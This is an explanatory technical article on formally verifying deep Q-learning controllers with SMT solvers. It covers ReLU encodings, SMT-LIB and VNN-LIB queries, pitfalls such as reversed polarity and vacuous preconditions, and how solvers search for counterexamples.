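# Formal verification of deep Q-learning policies with SMT solvers

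## Q-networks, greedy policies and satisfiability solvers

Formal verification of a deep Q-learning policy uses a logical solver to prove or refute a statement about every decision a trained controller can make within a stated range of situations. The controller is a neural network that scores each available action, and at every step it takes the action with the highest score. To check a requirement such as "never drive forward when an obstacle is close ahead", an engineer writes the network and the opposite of the requirement as constraints and passes them to a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver. This program decides whether logical constraints over numbers and other data can all hold at once. If they can, the requirement fails in at least one situation in the range; otherwise it holds in all of them.

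### States, rewards and Q-values

In reinforcement learning, an agent (here the controller) interacts with its environment in a loop. At each step the agent receives a state, which describes the situation through data such as distances and speeds or the pixels of a screen. It picks an action from a fixed list, then receives a new state and a reward, which is a number rating the result. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 reduces the weight of later rewards, so the agent's total return is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on. The Q-value of an action in a state is the return the agent can expect if it takes that action now and acts optimally afterwards. An agent that knew the true Q-values could act optimally without further planning by taking the action with the largest Q-value in each state.

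For a small problem a table can hold one estimate per state and action. Most robotic applications have continuous states, as Landers and Doryab (2023), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Verification*, point out, and no table can list those. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the table with a neural network, the Q-network, which takes a state as input and has one output for each action. A single pass through the network therefore scores every action. After the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′, deep Q-learning changes the network's weights θ as follows:

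θ ← θ + α · [ r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′; θ⁻) − Q(s, a; θ) ] · ∇Q(s, a; θ)

The bracketed term is the difference between the target and the network's current value for the action taken. The target combines the reward received with the best value predicted for the next state using θ⁻, an older copy of the weights that stays fixed for a while. If s′ ends the episode, the target is r alone. The gradient ∇Q gives the direction to move the weights to raise the current value, and the step size α sets how far to move them. Mnih and colleagues also stored past steps in a replay memory and trained on random samples from it, because consecutive steps are too similar to be good training data.

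The maximum in the target tends to select actions whose values the network overestimates, and the error spreads to earlier states. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) proposed Double DQN in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*. It selects the next action with the current weights θ but takes that action's value from the older copy θ⁻. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes this as partly correcting the overestimation.

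### The policy that a solver examines

Both training methods produce the same kind of network, so a solver can treat their results alike. Verification concerns the greedy policy, which always takes the highest-scoring action, so the controller's behaviour depends on the ranking of the outputs. Van Hasselt and colleagues observe that if every value were too high by the same amount, the preferences among actions would not change, and in the game Pong their DQN agent played optimally even though its value estimates were slightly too high. However, when two actions score almost equally, a tiny error in one output can change what the controller does.

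During training the agent has to explore, so it does not always follow the greedy policy. It usually follows an ε-greedy policy, which takes a random action with probability ε and the greedy action otherwise. Mnih and colleagues lowered ε from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames and still used 0.05 when measuring the game scores they reported. With four actions and a uniform random choice, ε = 0.05 gives every action at least a 1.25% chance at every step, however low its Q-value. Any requirement that the controller never take a certain action in a certain state would then be trivially false, so exploration is switched off for verification.

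Verification also freezes the weights, because each training update produces a slightly different function and a proof about one set of weights does not carry over to the next. With the weights frozen and exploration turned off, the policy is a fixed function from states to actions. A score measured with some exploration left on therefore belongs to a slightly different policy from the one the solver checks.

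### Why a ReLU network is piecewise linear

A feed-forward network passes numbers through a series of layers, with no loops back. Each node adds up the values from the previous layer, multiplied by fixed weights, adds a constant (the bias), and applies an activation function to the sum. The activation function in most of the work on verifying Q-networks is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x). If vᵢ stands for the list of values in layer i, Wᵢ for its weights and bᵢ for its biases, then

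vᵢ = max(0, Wᵢvᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ)

with the maximum taken node by node. The last layer of a Q-network leaves out the ReLU, so Q-values can be negative.

A ReLU is active when its input is positive, and passes that input on unchanged. Otherwise it is inactive and outputs 0. In both cases its output is a linear function of its input, so once it is fixed which ReLUs in a network are active, the whole network reduces to one linear formula, valid for the inputs that produce that combination. Across all inputs, the network is piecewise linear, meaning that it consists of many such linear pieces joined at their edges. For example, max(0, x) + max(0, −x) has two ReLUs and equals the absolute value of x, with slope −1 to the left of zero and +1 to the right. Two ReLUs could in principle have four combinations of active and inactive, but here the two ReLUs are never both active, and they are both inactive only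 at x = 0.

A network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive units, and practical networks have many ReLUs. The original Atari network of Mnih and colleagues is also piecewise linear, because its convolutional (image-processing) layers compute weighted sums and then apply ReLUs. Based on its layer sizes, and assuming no padding at the image edges, it has about 9,200 ReLUs and takes 28,224 pixel values as input.

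### Satisfiability, and what "modulo theories" adds

The satisfiability problem, in its basic form, is to decide whether a formula built from true-or-false variables with "and", "or" and "not" is satisfiable, meaning that some choice of values makes it true. For example, "A and not B" is satisfiable, but "A and not A" is not, because A can't be both true and false.

Formulas of that kind cannot speak about distances or Q-values directly. "Modulo theories" means that the formula may also contain statements from a further theory, with its own rules for what can be true. For ReLU networks the theory is linear real arithmetic, whose statements compare a sum of real variables, each multiplied by a constant, with another constant. Products of two variables are not allowed. Here the frozen weights turn out to matter again: because they are constants, "weight times node value" stays within the theory,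 whereas with unknown weights it would be a product of two unknowns. Two sets of constraints show the two possible results:

x ≥ 0, y ≥ 0, x + y ≤ 1, x − y ≥ 0.5 (satisfiable, for example by x = 0.75 and y = 0)

x ≥ 0, y ≥ 0, x + y ≤ 1, x − y ≥ 2 (unsatisfiable, because the first three constraints keep x − y at or below 1)

Weighted sums can be written directly in this language, but a ReLU needs an "or", because either its input is positive and the output equals the input, or its input is at most zero and the output is zero. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (Kuper, Katz and colleagues, 2018) attributes the difficulty of verification to these alternatives, since each ReLU adds another pair and the number of cases to examine can grow exponentially.

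### From "for all inputs" to a search for one

A safety requirement applies to every input in some region, but a solver searches for a single assignment of values. The engineer therefore negates the requirement, since the property holds for every input in the region exactly when "some input in the region violates the property" is unsatisfiable. The engineer gives the solver a query consisting of the network, a precondition that defines the region, and a postcondition that describes the forbidden output behaviour.

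Landers and Doryab use a network small enough to check by hand. It has inputs x and y between 0 and 1 and a single ReLU with output r = max(0, 2x + 8y). To prove that r is never negative, one adds the constraint r < 0 to the query. If the ReLU is active, r is positive; if it is inactive, r is 0. Both cases contradict r < 0, so the query is unsatisfiable and the claim is proved. To test the claim that r never exceeds 9, one adds r > 9 instead. This query is satisfiable because x = 1, y = 1 gives r = 10, so the claim is false.

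UNSAT means that no input satisfies the query, so the property holds for every input that the precondition allows. SAT means that some input satisfies the query, so the network violates the property as encoded, and the solver returns such an input as a counterexample. No verdict means that the run ended with neither answer because of a time limit, exhausted memory, an error or an "unknown" result.

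Papers differ on whether the output condition describes the desired outputs or the unsafe ones, so the convention is worth checking. Landers and Doryab use it for the desired outputs, while Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, define it as the set of unsafe outputs. But their example of a robot that must not drive forward into an obstacle uses the safe ranking of actions where their definition requires the unsafe one. Taken literally, that query would return SAT if the robot turns away for at least one input, which is what it should do.

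### What test episodes leave open

Running the controller in simulation takes less work than any of this and can expose a violation. It cannot show that a continuous region contains no violations, because the region contains infinitely many inputs and any number of episodes visits only finitely many. For example, if the violating inputs fill one billionth of the region, a test with 1.5 million inputs drawn uniformly from it would miss them all about 99.85% of the time. Episodes also don't sample the region uniformly. They follow the states that the policy tends to reach from its starting points, so they may never reach some rare states. A large sample without violations does support a statement about how often violations occur under the test conditions, which is useful but weaker than a proof that they never occur.

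Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) report in *Reluplex* that earlier certification work on aircraft collision avoidance simulated 1.5 million encounters. They judge simulation insufficient to prove that a continuous neural network has no faults.

### Soundness and completeness

A verifier is sound if it never declares that a violated property holds. It is complete if, given enough time and memory, it always reaches a correct verdict. Some verifiers are sound but incomplete. For example, one technique that takes little compute tracks only the lowest and highest value that each node could take. It is sound because these bounds always contain the true values. But for the absolute-value network above, with x between −1 and 1, each ReLU outputs a value between 0 and 1, so the technique bounds the sum by 2, although the true maximum is 1. It therefore cannot confirm that the output always stays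 below 1.5.

Solvers that examine the ReLU cases exactly avoid this loss of precision but take longer to run. Katz and colleagues proved that checking such properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm solves every instance quickly. They also proved that the Reluplex procedure is sound and complete, but those proofs do not cover the rounding errors in their program, which used floating-point arithmetic because exact fractions are usually at least ten times slower. They monitored the accumulated rounding error and corrected it when it grew too large, but they state that this does not guarantee soundness.

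### From a handful of neurons to Marabou

Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella published an early SMT check of neural networks in 2010. Their networks had smooth, S-shaped activation functions, which they replaced with piecewise linear approximations before calling a general-purpose solver. Later accounts differ on how large a network this method could handle. Kuper and colleagues put the limit at fewer than ten neurons, while Katz and colleagues put it at 10 to 20 hidden nodes.

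In 2017, Reluplex built the ReLU into the solver as a basic relation, so the solver could often delay examining a ReLU's two cases until it needed to. Katz and colleagues compared it with existing tools on eight simple satisfiable queries, allowing four hours for each. Among the SMT solvers, CVC4 and Z3 solved none, while Yices and MathSat solved two each. Gurobi, a linear programming solver, solved three. Reluplex solved all eight, taking at most 93 seconds per query.

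These experiments used 45 networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers. It takes five numbers that describe the position, heading and speed of an intruding aircraft relative to one's own, and scores five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, strong left, weak right and strong right. One property requires the clear-of-conflict score to stay below a threshold when the intruder is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved this property for 41 networks, in about 110 hours of total computing time, and timed out on the other four. For a different property, it found a counterexample showing a discrepancy that had already appeared in simulations.

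These networks resemble Q-networks but were not trained by deep Q-learning. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, explain that such networks began as a table of scores produced by dynamic programming, which computes values from a known model of the environment. Even a thinned-out version of the table covered 120 million states with five scores each and took more than 2 gigabytes, too much for certified avionics. The engineers then compressed the table by fitting a neural network to it with supervised regression. Katz and colleagues likewise describe their 45 networks as a replacement for the table. The regression targets are fixed table entries, whereas the targets in deep Q-learning depend on the network's own changing estimates. The aircraft results are therefore good evidence about what a solver can handle,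 but they provide little evidence about how often deep Q-learning produces unsafe policies.

Compression changed the policy, which is a reason to verify the network as well as the table. In one comparison by Julian and colleagues, a network trained with an ordinary squared-error loss kept the table's turn advisories in only 72–74% of the states concerned. A loss function that penalised changes in the ranking more heavily raised this to 90–94%. Julian and colleagues treat the highest score as the best advisory, whereas Katz and colleagues treat the lowest as the best.

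Marabou extends Reluplex and, like it, combines linear arithmetic with case splits on ReLUs. Marzari and colleagues list it as sound and complete for both fully connected and convolutional networks, and as usable on trained reinforcement-learning policies without substantial reformulation. They also class it as a step-wise tool, meaning that on its own it analyses one decision of the policy at a time.

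## Writing the query for a single decision

Consider a robot that at each step either drives forward ("go") or stands still ("wait"). Its Q-network has two inputs, both scaled to lie between 0 and 1: the measured distance d to the nearest obstacle and the uncertainty u of the distance sensor. It has two ReLUs and computes

Q(go) = 2 · ReLU(d − u)

Q(wait) = ReLU(u − d) + 0.3

When d is larger than u, the second ReLU outputs 0 and Q(wait) stays at 0.3. Q(go) reaches that value when d − u = 0.15. The greedy policy therefore goes when d − u is above 0.15 and waits when it is below, and at exactly 0.15 the two scores tie. An engineer wants to check two requirements:

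- Property A: the robot waits whenever d is at most 0.2 and u is at least 0.5.
- Property B: the robot waits whenever d is at most 0.5 and u is at least 0.2.

The policy is simple enough to show without a solver that A holds and B fails. Checking larger Q-networks requires a solver, but the queries contain the same kinds of constraint.

### Inputs, bounds and units

The query declares one real variable for each input and gives it a lower and an upper bound. For the robot, the bounds are 0 ≤ d ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ u ≤ 1. Property A narrows them to 0 ≤ d ≤ 0.2 and 0.5 ≤ u ≤ 1. A region defined by a separate interval for each input is called a box.

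The bounds must use the network's units, which often differ from those of the requirement. Suppose the sensor reaches 5 metres and the software divides each reading by 5. "Within one metre" then becomes d ≤ 0.2. Other software subtracts the mean m of the training data and divides by its standard deviation s, so a limit of c on the raw reading becomes a limit of (c − m)/s on the input.

Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli (2021) give a drone example in *Formal Verification of Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Tasks in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which introduces the verification tool ProVe. The drone's four distance inputs are normalised so that 1 stands for one metre or more. They assume that the drone, at top speed, needs at least 0.07 metres to turn away and avoid a collision, so they encode "obstacle close on the right" as the interval from 0 to 0.07. Every distance of one metre or more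 gives the same input value, so no property of this network can distinguish an obstacle at two metres from one at ten.

A single situation can also correspond to many inputs. In DeepRM, a scheduler that assigns jobs to a cloud's processors and memory, infinitely many input values describe a processor that is 50% busy. When Kazak, Barrett and colleagues (2019) checked DeepRM in *Verifying Deep-RL-Driven Systems*, they fixed the inputs that describe the waiting jobs and put lower and upper bounds on the inputs for resource use, so that one query covered all the values with the same meaning.

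Sometimes nobody knows the right bounds in advance. Amir, Maayan and colleagues (2023), in *Verifying Generalization in Deep Learning*, chose some bounds to match the situations they wanted to test and took others from simulations of the trained controllers. Bounds taken from simulations can exclude states that the simulations never reached, and the solver's answer then doesn't cover those states. In one of their tasks, a cart could be on either of two stretches of track, from −10 to −2.4 or from 2.4 to 10, and they treated each stretch as a separate case.

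For many properties, the region is a small neighbourhood of one chosen state. Marzari and colleagues describe this as a way to represent sensor noise or state-estimation errors. Linear arithmetic has no absolute-value operation, so to let an input x differ from its chosen value c by at most 0.1, the engineer writes x − c ≤ 0.1 and c − x ≤ 0.1.

### One equation per neuron

Each neuron needs a variable for its weighted sum and, if it has a ReLU, another for the ReLU's output. *Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks* (2020) defines a query in the same way, as a set of linear constraints and ReLU constraints that must all hold, with a pair of variables for each ReLU. For the robot the constraints are:

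z₁ = d − u

z₂ = u − d

h₁ = ReLU(z₁)

h₂ = ReLU(z₂)

q_go = 2h₁

q_wait = h₂ + 0.3

The weights and the bias are constants, so only the two ReLU lines are nonlinear. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) notes that the size of such an encoding grows in proportion to the number of nodes and connections. Writing the query therefore stays easy even for networks too large for a solver to handle.

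The solver looks for values of all eight variables at once, and the equations force these values to match a real pass through the network. If the engineer left out the line for q_wait, the solver could set q_wait to −100 and report a violation of property A that the robot can never commit. The encoding must also allow every behaviour of the network, or the solver could return UNSAT even though a violation exists.

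### The ReLU as two cases or as an integer

For an SMT solver, the engineer can write the first ReLU as a choice between two cases:

(z₁ ≥ 0 and h₁ = z₁) or (z₁ ≤ 0 and h₁ = 0)

Both cases include z₁ = 0, which does no harm because both give h₁ = 0 there.

A mixed-integer solver accepts linear constraints and variables restricted to whole numbers, but has no "or". The engineer therefore adds a variable a that can only be 0 or 1 and marks whether the ReLU is active. Suppose that z always lies between a negative number L and a positive number U. Then four linear constraints describe h = ReLU(z) exactly:

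h ≥ 0

h ≥ z

h ≤ U · a

h ≤ z − L · (1 − a)

If a = 1, the last line becomes h ≤ z, which together with h ≥ z gives h = z. The third line becomes h ≤ U, which adds no new constraint. If a = 0, the third line becomes h ≤ 0, so h = 0, and the second line then requires z ≤ 0. For the robot's first ReLU, L = −1 and U = 1, so the last two lines become h₁ ≤ a₁ and h₁ ≤ z₁ + 1 − a₁.

L and U must be true bounds. If the engineer set U to 0.1 by mistake, the constraints would exclude every input with d − u above 0.1. Q(go) could then never exceed 0.2, and the solver would return UNSAT for the property B query even though the property fails.

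Good bounds can also remove the choice. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* points out that a ReLU needs no "or" if it stays active or stays inactive for every input the precondition allows. Under property A, z₁ lies between −1 and −0.3 and z₂ between 0.3 and 1, so the engineer can replace the ReLUs with h₁ = 0 and h₂ = z₂. Under property B, both sums can be positive or negative, so both ReLUs still need an "or".

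*Verifiable Safety Q-Filters via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Multiplicative Q-Networks* (2025) applies a mixed-integer encoding to Q-networks with ReLUs. Because its networks are multiplicative, the resulting problem has quadratic as well as linear constraints, so it falls outside linear arithmetic.

Neither encoding represents smooth activation functions exactly. For the sigmoid, an S-shaped function with outputs between 0 and 1, the textbook divides the possible inputs into intervals and allows any output in the range that the function covers on each interval. For example, an input between 0 and 1 may produce anything between 0.5 and 0.73. An UNSAT answer remains valid because the true output is always among those allowed, but a SAT answer may depend on an output that the network never produces. When Kazak and colleagues checked Custard, an internet congestion controller with smooth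 activations, they trained a similar network with ReLUs that earned similar rewards and verified that network instead. Their result therefore applies only to the replacement network.

### From a requirement to inequalities between Q-values

The greedy policy takes the action with the largest Q-value. An action a has the largest value, possibly tied with others, exactly when Q(a) ≥ Q(b) for every other action b. These conditions are linear inequalities between output variables, so the query does not need to compute a maximum.

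With two actions, "the robot waits" means q_wait > q_go, so the query must include the negation, the single inequality q_go ≥ q_wait. With three or more actions, the form of the negation depends on whether an action is forbidden or required.

If the requirement is "never take action a", a violation is an input where a scores at least as high as every other action. The query joins the inequalities, one for each other action, in a conjunction ("and"). If the requirement is "always take action a", a violation is an input where at least one other action scores at least as high as a, so the query joins the inequalities in a disjunction ("or").

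Some requirements allow several actions. One property that Kazak and colleagues checked in DeepRM requires the scheduler to start one of five small jobs when the processors and memory are half free. A violation is an input where some action outside the permitted set scores at least as high as every action inside it.

| Requirement | Forbidden behaviour in the query | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Never take action a | Q(a) ≥ Q(b) for every other action b | Conjunction, one query |
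| Always take action a | Q(b) ≥ Q(a) for at least one other action b | Disjunction, one query per rival |
| Always take an action from set S | Some action outside S scores at least as high as every action in S | Disjunction of conjunctions, one query per action outside S |

"Never go" and "always wait" differ once the robot has a third action, "turn", whose Q-value is always 0.7. In the region of property A, "never go" still holds because Q(go) is 0 there, but "always wait" fails. At d = 0.2 and u = 0.5, Q(wait) is 0.6, so the robot turns. Which property to verify depends on whether turning is acceptable in that situation.

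Corsi, Marzari and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning and Formal Verification for Safe Colonoscopy Navigation*, chose the "never" form for a simulated endoscope with five actions. They chose it because prescribing a particular alternative would limit the policy's ability to find good strategies of its own. The controller receives the camera image as a 4 × 4 grid of brightness values, scaled between 0 and 1. Bright squares mean that the wall of the colon is close, and each of the four properties forbids movement towards the bright side. Each precondition limits every square to either 0 to 0.6, for a clear area, or 0.8 to 1, for a nearby wall. An image with any square between 0.6 and 0.8 therefore falls outside all four properties.

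The "always" form is common for image classifiers. A classifier is robust around an image if small changes to the image never change the predicted class. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports the rules of this annual competition, in which the query for this property is a disjunction that is true if any other class is predicted.

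The competition format accepts disjunctions, but some solvers do not. Marabou, as Kazak and colleagues used it in 2019, accepted only conjunctions of linear constraints. Users usually work around this by running one query per rival action, so checking that a policy with five actions always chooses "wait" takes four queries. The property holds only if all four return UNSAT, and a single SAT refutes it.

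Splitting a conjunction in the same way can produce a false alarm. With the third action included, go beats wait at an input in the region of property B. At d = 0.5 and u = 0.2, go scores 0.6 and wait scores 0.3. But turn scores 0.7 there, so the robot doesn't choose go. Even if go beat each rival somewhere in the region, it might never beat all of them at the same input. However, UNSAT for a single pair is enough for a proof. Q(go) never reaches Q(turn) in this region, so the robot never chooses go there.

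### The two queries in full

SMT-LIB is the standard text format for SMT solvers. Operators come before their arguments, so (<= d 0.2) means d ≤ 0.2. The query for property A, with only the original two actions, is:

```
(set-logic QF_LRA)
(declare-const d Real)
(declare-const u Real)
(declare-const z1 Real)
(declare-const z2 Real)
(declare-const h1 Real)
(declare-const h2 Real)
(declare-const go Real)
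(declare-const wait Real)

; precondition of property A
(assert (and (<= 0.0 d) (<= d 0.2)))
(assert (and (<= 0.5 u) (<= u 1.0)))

; network
(assert (= z1 (- d u)))
(assert (= z2 (- u d)))
(assert (or (and (>= z1 0.0) (= h1 z1))
            (and (<= z1 0.0) (= h1 0.0))))
(assert (or (and (>= z2 0.0) (= h2 z2))
            (and (<= z2 0.0) (= h2 0.0))))
(assert (= go (* 2.0 h1)))
(assert (= wait (+ h2 0.3)))

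; forbidden behaviour
(assert (>= go wait))
(check-sat)
```

The first line selects linear real arithmetic, and the last runs the solver. The result is UNSAT, which is easy to confirm by hand. The precondition keeps d − u at or below −0.3, so the first ReLU is inactive and go = 0. The second ReLU outputs at least 0.3, so wait is at least 0.6. The last assertion, go ≥ wait, therefore cannot hold.

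For property B, the engineer changes only the two precondition lines, to 0 ≤ d ≤ 0.5 and 0.2 ≤ u ≤ 1. The solver now returns SAT. One counterexample is d = 0.5 and u = 0.2, with h₁ = 0.3 and h₂ = 0, which gives go = 0.6 and wait = 0.3. The solver could also return a different counterexample, since the violating inputs fill a triangle with corners at (0.5, 0.2), (0.35, 0.2) and (0.5, 0.35), about 2.8% of the region that property B covers.

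VNN-LIB is a format made for neural networks. The query contains only the conditions on inputs and outputs, while the network stays in a separate file, normally in the ONNX exchange format. The engineer therefore doesn't have to write out the neurons, and the solver works on the same file that the robot runs. In version 2.0 of the format, which Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, define, the query for property B looks like this, after an opening line that gives the version:

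```
(declare-network robot
  (declare-input X real [1,2])
  (declare-output Y real [1,2]))

(assert (>= X[0,0] 0.0))
(assert (<= X[0,0] 0.5))
(assert (>= X[0,1] 0.2))
(assert (<= X[0,1] 1.0))
(assert (>= Y[0,0] Y[0,1]))
```

X[0,0] is d, X[0,1] is u, Y[0,0] is the score for go, and Y[0,1] is the score for wait. The type "real" allows the solver to treat the network as a function on real numbers, although the deployed network computes with rounded numbers.

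Roy and colleagues wrote the new version partly because version 1.0 had no formal syntax, and solvers had adopted incompatible variants. The new rules allow automatic detection of some mistakes, such as an index outside the declared size of the input, but not of two inputs in the wrong order, since both are real numbers. If the engineer swapped d and u in property A, the query would cover d ≥ 0.5 and u ≤ 0.2, where the robot goes at every input, and would return SAT.

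The format has "and" and "or" but no "not", so the engineer has to negate the requirement by hand. "Not (wait > go)" becomes go ≥ wait. When conditions are joined by "and", their negations are joined by "or", and vice versa.

### Ties, strict inequalities and margins

When d − u is exactly 0.15, the robot's two scores are equal and its choice depends on how the software breaks ties. Many programs pick the first tied action in the list. Using ≥ in the query counts every tie as a violation, while using > counts none.

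Choosing between go ≥ wait and go > wait in the query can change the answer. Suppose the requirement is to wait whenever d is at most 0.35 and u is at least 0.2. The largest possible value of d − u is 0.15, at the corner d = 0.35 and u = 0.2, where both scores are 0.3. The solver therefore returns SAT for go ≥ wait, with that corner as the only counterexample, and UNSAT for go > wait.

The version with ≥ is the cautious choice, because an UNSAT result holds for any tie-breaking rule. An engineer who knows the rule can encode it exactly. If the software takes the first of the tied actions, it selects an action when that action's Q-value is strictly higher than the Q-value of every action earlier in the list and at least as high as that of every later one.

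A strict inequality in the requirement becomes a non-strict one in the query. Amir and colleagues give a small example in which a network's output should be strictly below 25 for all non-negative inputs. Any non-negative input that gives an output of at least 25 satisfies the query, such as (0, 4), which gives 28. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* presents its solving algorithm for non-strict inequalities only, noting that the method extends to strict ones but that most properties of neural networks don't need them.

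Engineers can also require a margin, so that the right action must win by more than some amount m. The forbidden behaviour then becomes

q_go + m ≥ q_wait

With m = 0.1, the query counts an input as a violation once d − u reaches 0.1, before the robot changes its choice. Property A passes because the smallest lead that wait has over go in its region is 0.6, at d = 0.2 and u = 0.5. The query therefore returns UNSAT for every margin below 0.6.

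A margin protects the result against small numerical differences between the solver and the running controller. At d = 0.35 and u = 0.2, exact arithmetic gives a tie, but 64-bit floating-point arithmetic makes d − u slightly less than 0.15, so a program that follows the formulas above would wait. In another network, rounding can lead the controller to choose the forbidden action. A margin larger than the possible error prevents this.

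The margin can also go on the other side:

q_go ≥ q_wait + m

This version searches only for clear violations, which is useful for finding counterexamples that can't be due to rounding. But UNSAT then proves less, because it doesn't rule out violations smaller than m. In the region of property B, the Q-value of go exceeds that of wait by at most 0.3, so a query with m = 0.4 returns UNSAT even though the robot breaks the property.

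A sensible margin depends on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying every reward by ten would also multiply the true Q-values by ten and leave the best action in each state unchanged, but a margin of 0.1 would then be only a tenth as large relative to the Q-values.

### Preconditions that no input satisfies

If the precondition is contradictory, the query returns UNSAT for every network, however badly it behaves. This result is called vacuous, and it looks the same as a real proof.

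Mixing units can easily make a query's constraints contradictory. Suppose the robot must wait when the measured distance is at least 2 metres but the uncertainty u is at least 0.5. If d is the distance divided by the sensor's 5-metre range, the first condition should be d ≥ 0.4. If the engineer writes d ≥ 2 instead, it contradicts the bound d ≤ 1, and the query returns UNSAT even though the policy violates the rule. The correct query returns SAT because, for example, go scores 1.0 and wait scores only 0.3 at d = 1 and u = 0.5.

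To test for this error, the engineer removes the postcondition and runs the query again. The solver should now return SAT, because some input should satisfy the precondition. That input is also worth inspecting, since it may describe a different situation from the one intended. If the precondition joins several boxes with "or", each box needs its own test, because one non-empty box makes the whole precondition satisfiable.

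### Inputs that cannot occur together

A box lets every input vary independently, but real measurements often depend on each other. Kazak and colleagues encountered this problem with Pensieve, a system that chooses the resolution of streamed video. Its inputs include recent download times and network throughput. For each piece of video, throughput multiplied by download time must equal the size of the piece. Their solver could not accept this constraint because it multiplies two variables.

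They therefore ran 160 queries for each property. Each query fixed the download times and limited the throughput to a realistic range for those times. The queries took 40 seconds each on average and produced counterexamples to both properties. The 160 cases did not cover all possible download times, so 160 UNSAT answers would not have proved either property.

Linear relationships are easier to include. In their Custard queries, Kazak and colleagues required the past observations to equal one another and the sending rate to equal the receiving rate, which takes only linear equations. For the robot, suppose sensor tests showed that the uncertainty u is never less than 0.8 times the distance d. The counterexample to property B, d = 0.5 and u = 0.2, would then be impossible, since u would have to be at least 0.4. After the engineer adds u ≥ 0.8d to the query, d − u can't exceed 0.1 in this region,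 and the answer changes to UNSAT.

A box that is too large can produce counterexamples that never occur in practice, but an UNSAT answer still holds for every real state inside it. Extra constraints can exclude states that do occur. For example, if the sensor sometimes reports less uncertainty than the tests suggested, the UNSAT answer no longer covers those readings. Kazak and colleagues recommend considering verification when choosing the network's inputs, and avoiding inputs that are tightly linked.

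### Reversed polarity

A query that describes the right behaviours can still lead to the wrong conclusion if someone confuses desired with forbidden behaviour. *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Corsi, Amir and colleagues, 2024) follows the usual convention, in which the postcondition describes the forbidden behaviour, so UNSAT is the good result. Under the competition rules that Kaulen and colleagues report, each specification also defines a counterexample.

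The 2021 paper on ProVe reverses the usual meanings of SAT and UNSAT. Corsi and colleagues state the property as the desired behaviour and write that a solver returns SAT if it finds no counterexample, so SAT means "the property is respected" and UNSAT means that at least one input violates it. This convention is consistent within the paper, but applying it to the output of an ordinary SMT solver is dangerous. The query for property B returns SAT, which under the ProVe convention would certify a robot that drives forward when it should wait.

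In the obstacle example of Marzari and colleagues, the formula is reversed. Their postcondition is max(y₁, y₂) > y₀, where y₀, y₁ and y₂ are the scores for forward, left and right. This appears to describe the safe outcome rather than the unsafe one, which is y₀ ≥ y₁ and y₀ ≥ y₂.

The colonoscopy paper by Corsi and colleagues contains both versions. It first introduces the postcondition as the desired output and gives a formula for finding an input that satisfies it, so copying only that formula would produce the wrong query. Later it correctly explains that the solver searches for an input that satisfies the negation of the postcondition.

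For the robot, the reversed postcondition is q_wait > q_go. With it, the query for property A returns SAT, for example at d = 0 and u = 1, where the robot correctly waits. An engineer who checks this counterexample will notice the mistake. The mistake is more serious when the controller violates a property everywhere. Suppose the robot must wait whenever d is at least 0.9 and u is at most 0.1. The robot goes at every input in this region, so no input satisfies q_wait > q_go and the reversed query returns UNSAT, which the engineer would read as a proof of safety.

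Testing the query on known inputs catches a reversed postcondition before the real run. The engineer picks one state where the controller takes the forbidden action and one where it does not, then runs the query with the input variables fixed to each state. The robot goes at d = 0.5 and u = 0.2, so a correct query for "wait" must return SAT. It waits at d = 0 and u = 1, so the query must return UNSAT. If the results are swapped, the postcondition is reversed.

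## How the solver searches for a violation

If a query had only linear constraints, linear programming could solve it efficiently, even with thousands of them. But each ReLU adds two cases to consider, and solvers differ in when they split into these cases and how many splits they can avoid.

### Alternating between logic and arithmetic

General SMT solvers such as Z3 use DPLL(T). DPLL is the Davis-Putnam-Logemann-Loveland algorithm for solving true-or-false formulas, and T is the theory, here linear real arithmetic. A Boolean part chooses which side of each "or" should hold, and an arithmetic part checks whether the chosen linear constraints can all hold together. If they can, the answer is SAT. If they can't, the arithmetic part identifies the conflicting constraints, and the Boolean part records that this combination is impossible and chooses again. The answer is UNSAT once the recorded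 conflicts rule out every choice.

For Query B, the solver checks whether the robot can drive forward when d is at most 0.5 and u is at least 0.2. The first ReLU receives d − u, which ranges from −1 to 0.3, and the second receives u − d, which ranges from −0.3 to 1. Each ReLU could therefore be active or inactive.

Suppose the Boolean part first makes ReLU 1 inactive and ReLU 2 active. Then Q(go) is 0 and Q(wait) is at least 0.3, which contradicts the forbidden behaviour Q(go) ≥ Q(wait). Making both ReLUs inactive leads to the same contradiction because Q(go) is still 0. If both are active, d − u and u − d must both be at least 0, so both are 0 and Q(go) is again too low. The remaining choice makes ReLU 1 active and ReLU 2 inactive. The constraints then only require d − u to be at least 0.15, which d = 0.5 and u = 0.2 satisfy, so the solver returns SAT with that counterexample.

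Adding the constraint that the output of ReLU 2 is never negative shortens this search. Q(wait) is then at least 0.3 whether ReLU 2 is active or inactive, so making ReLU 1 inactive causes a contradiction by itself. Storing that fact lets the solver rule out two of the four combinations.

The order of the choices also affects how quickly the solver finds a counterexample. If it happens to try the right combination first, it can stop immediately, but it can return UNSAT only after ruling out every case.

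### Using bounds to avoid case splits

In query A, the input bounds fix ReLU 1 as inactive and ReLU 2 as active. A solver that computes these bounds first can therefore prove UNSAT without a case split.

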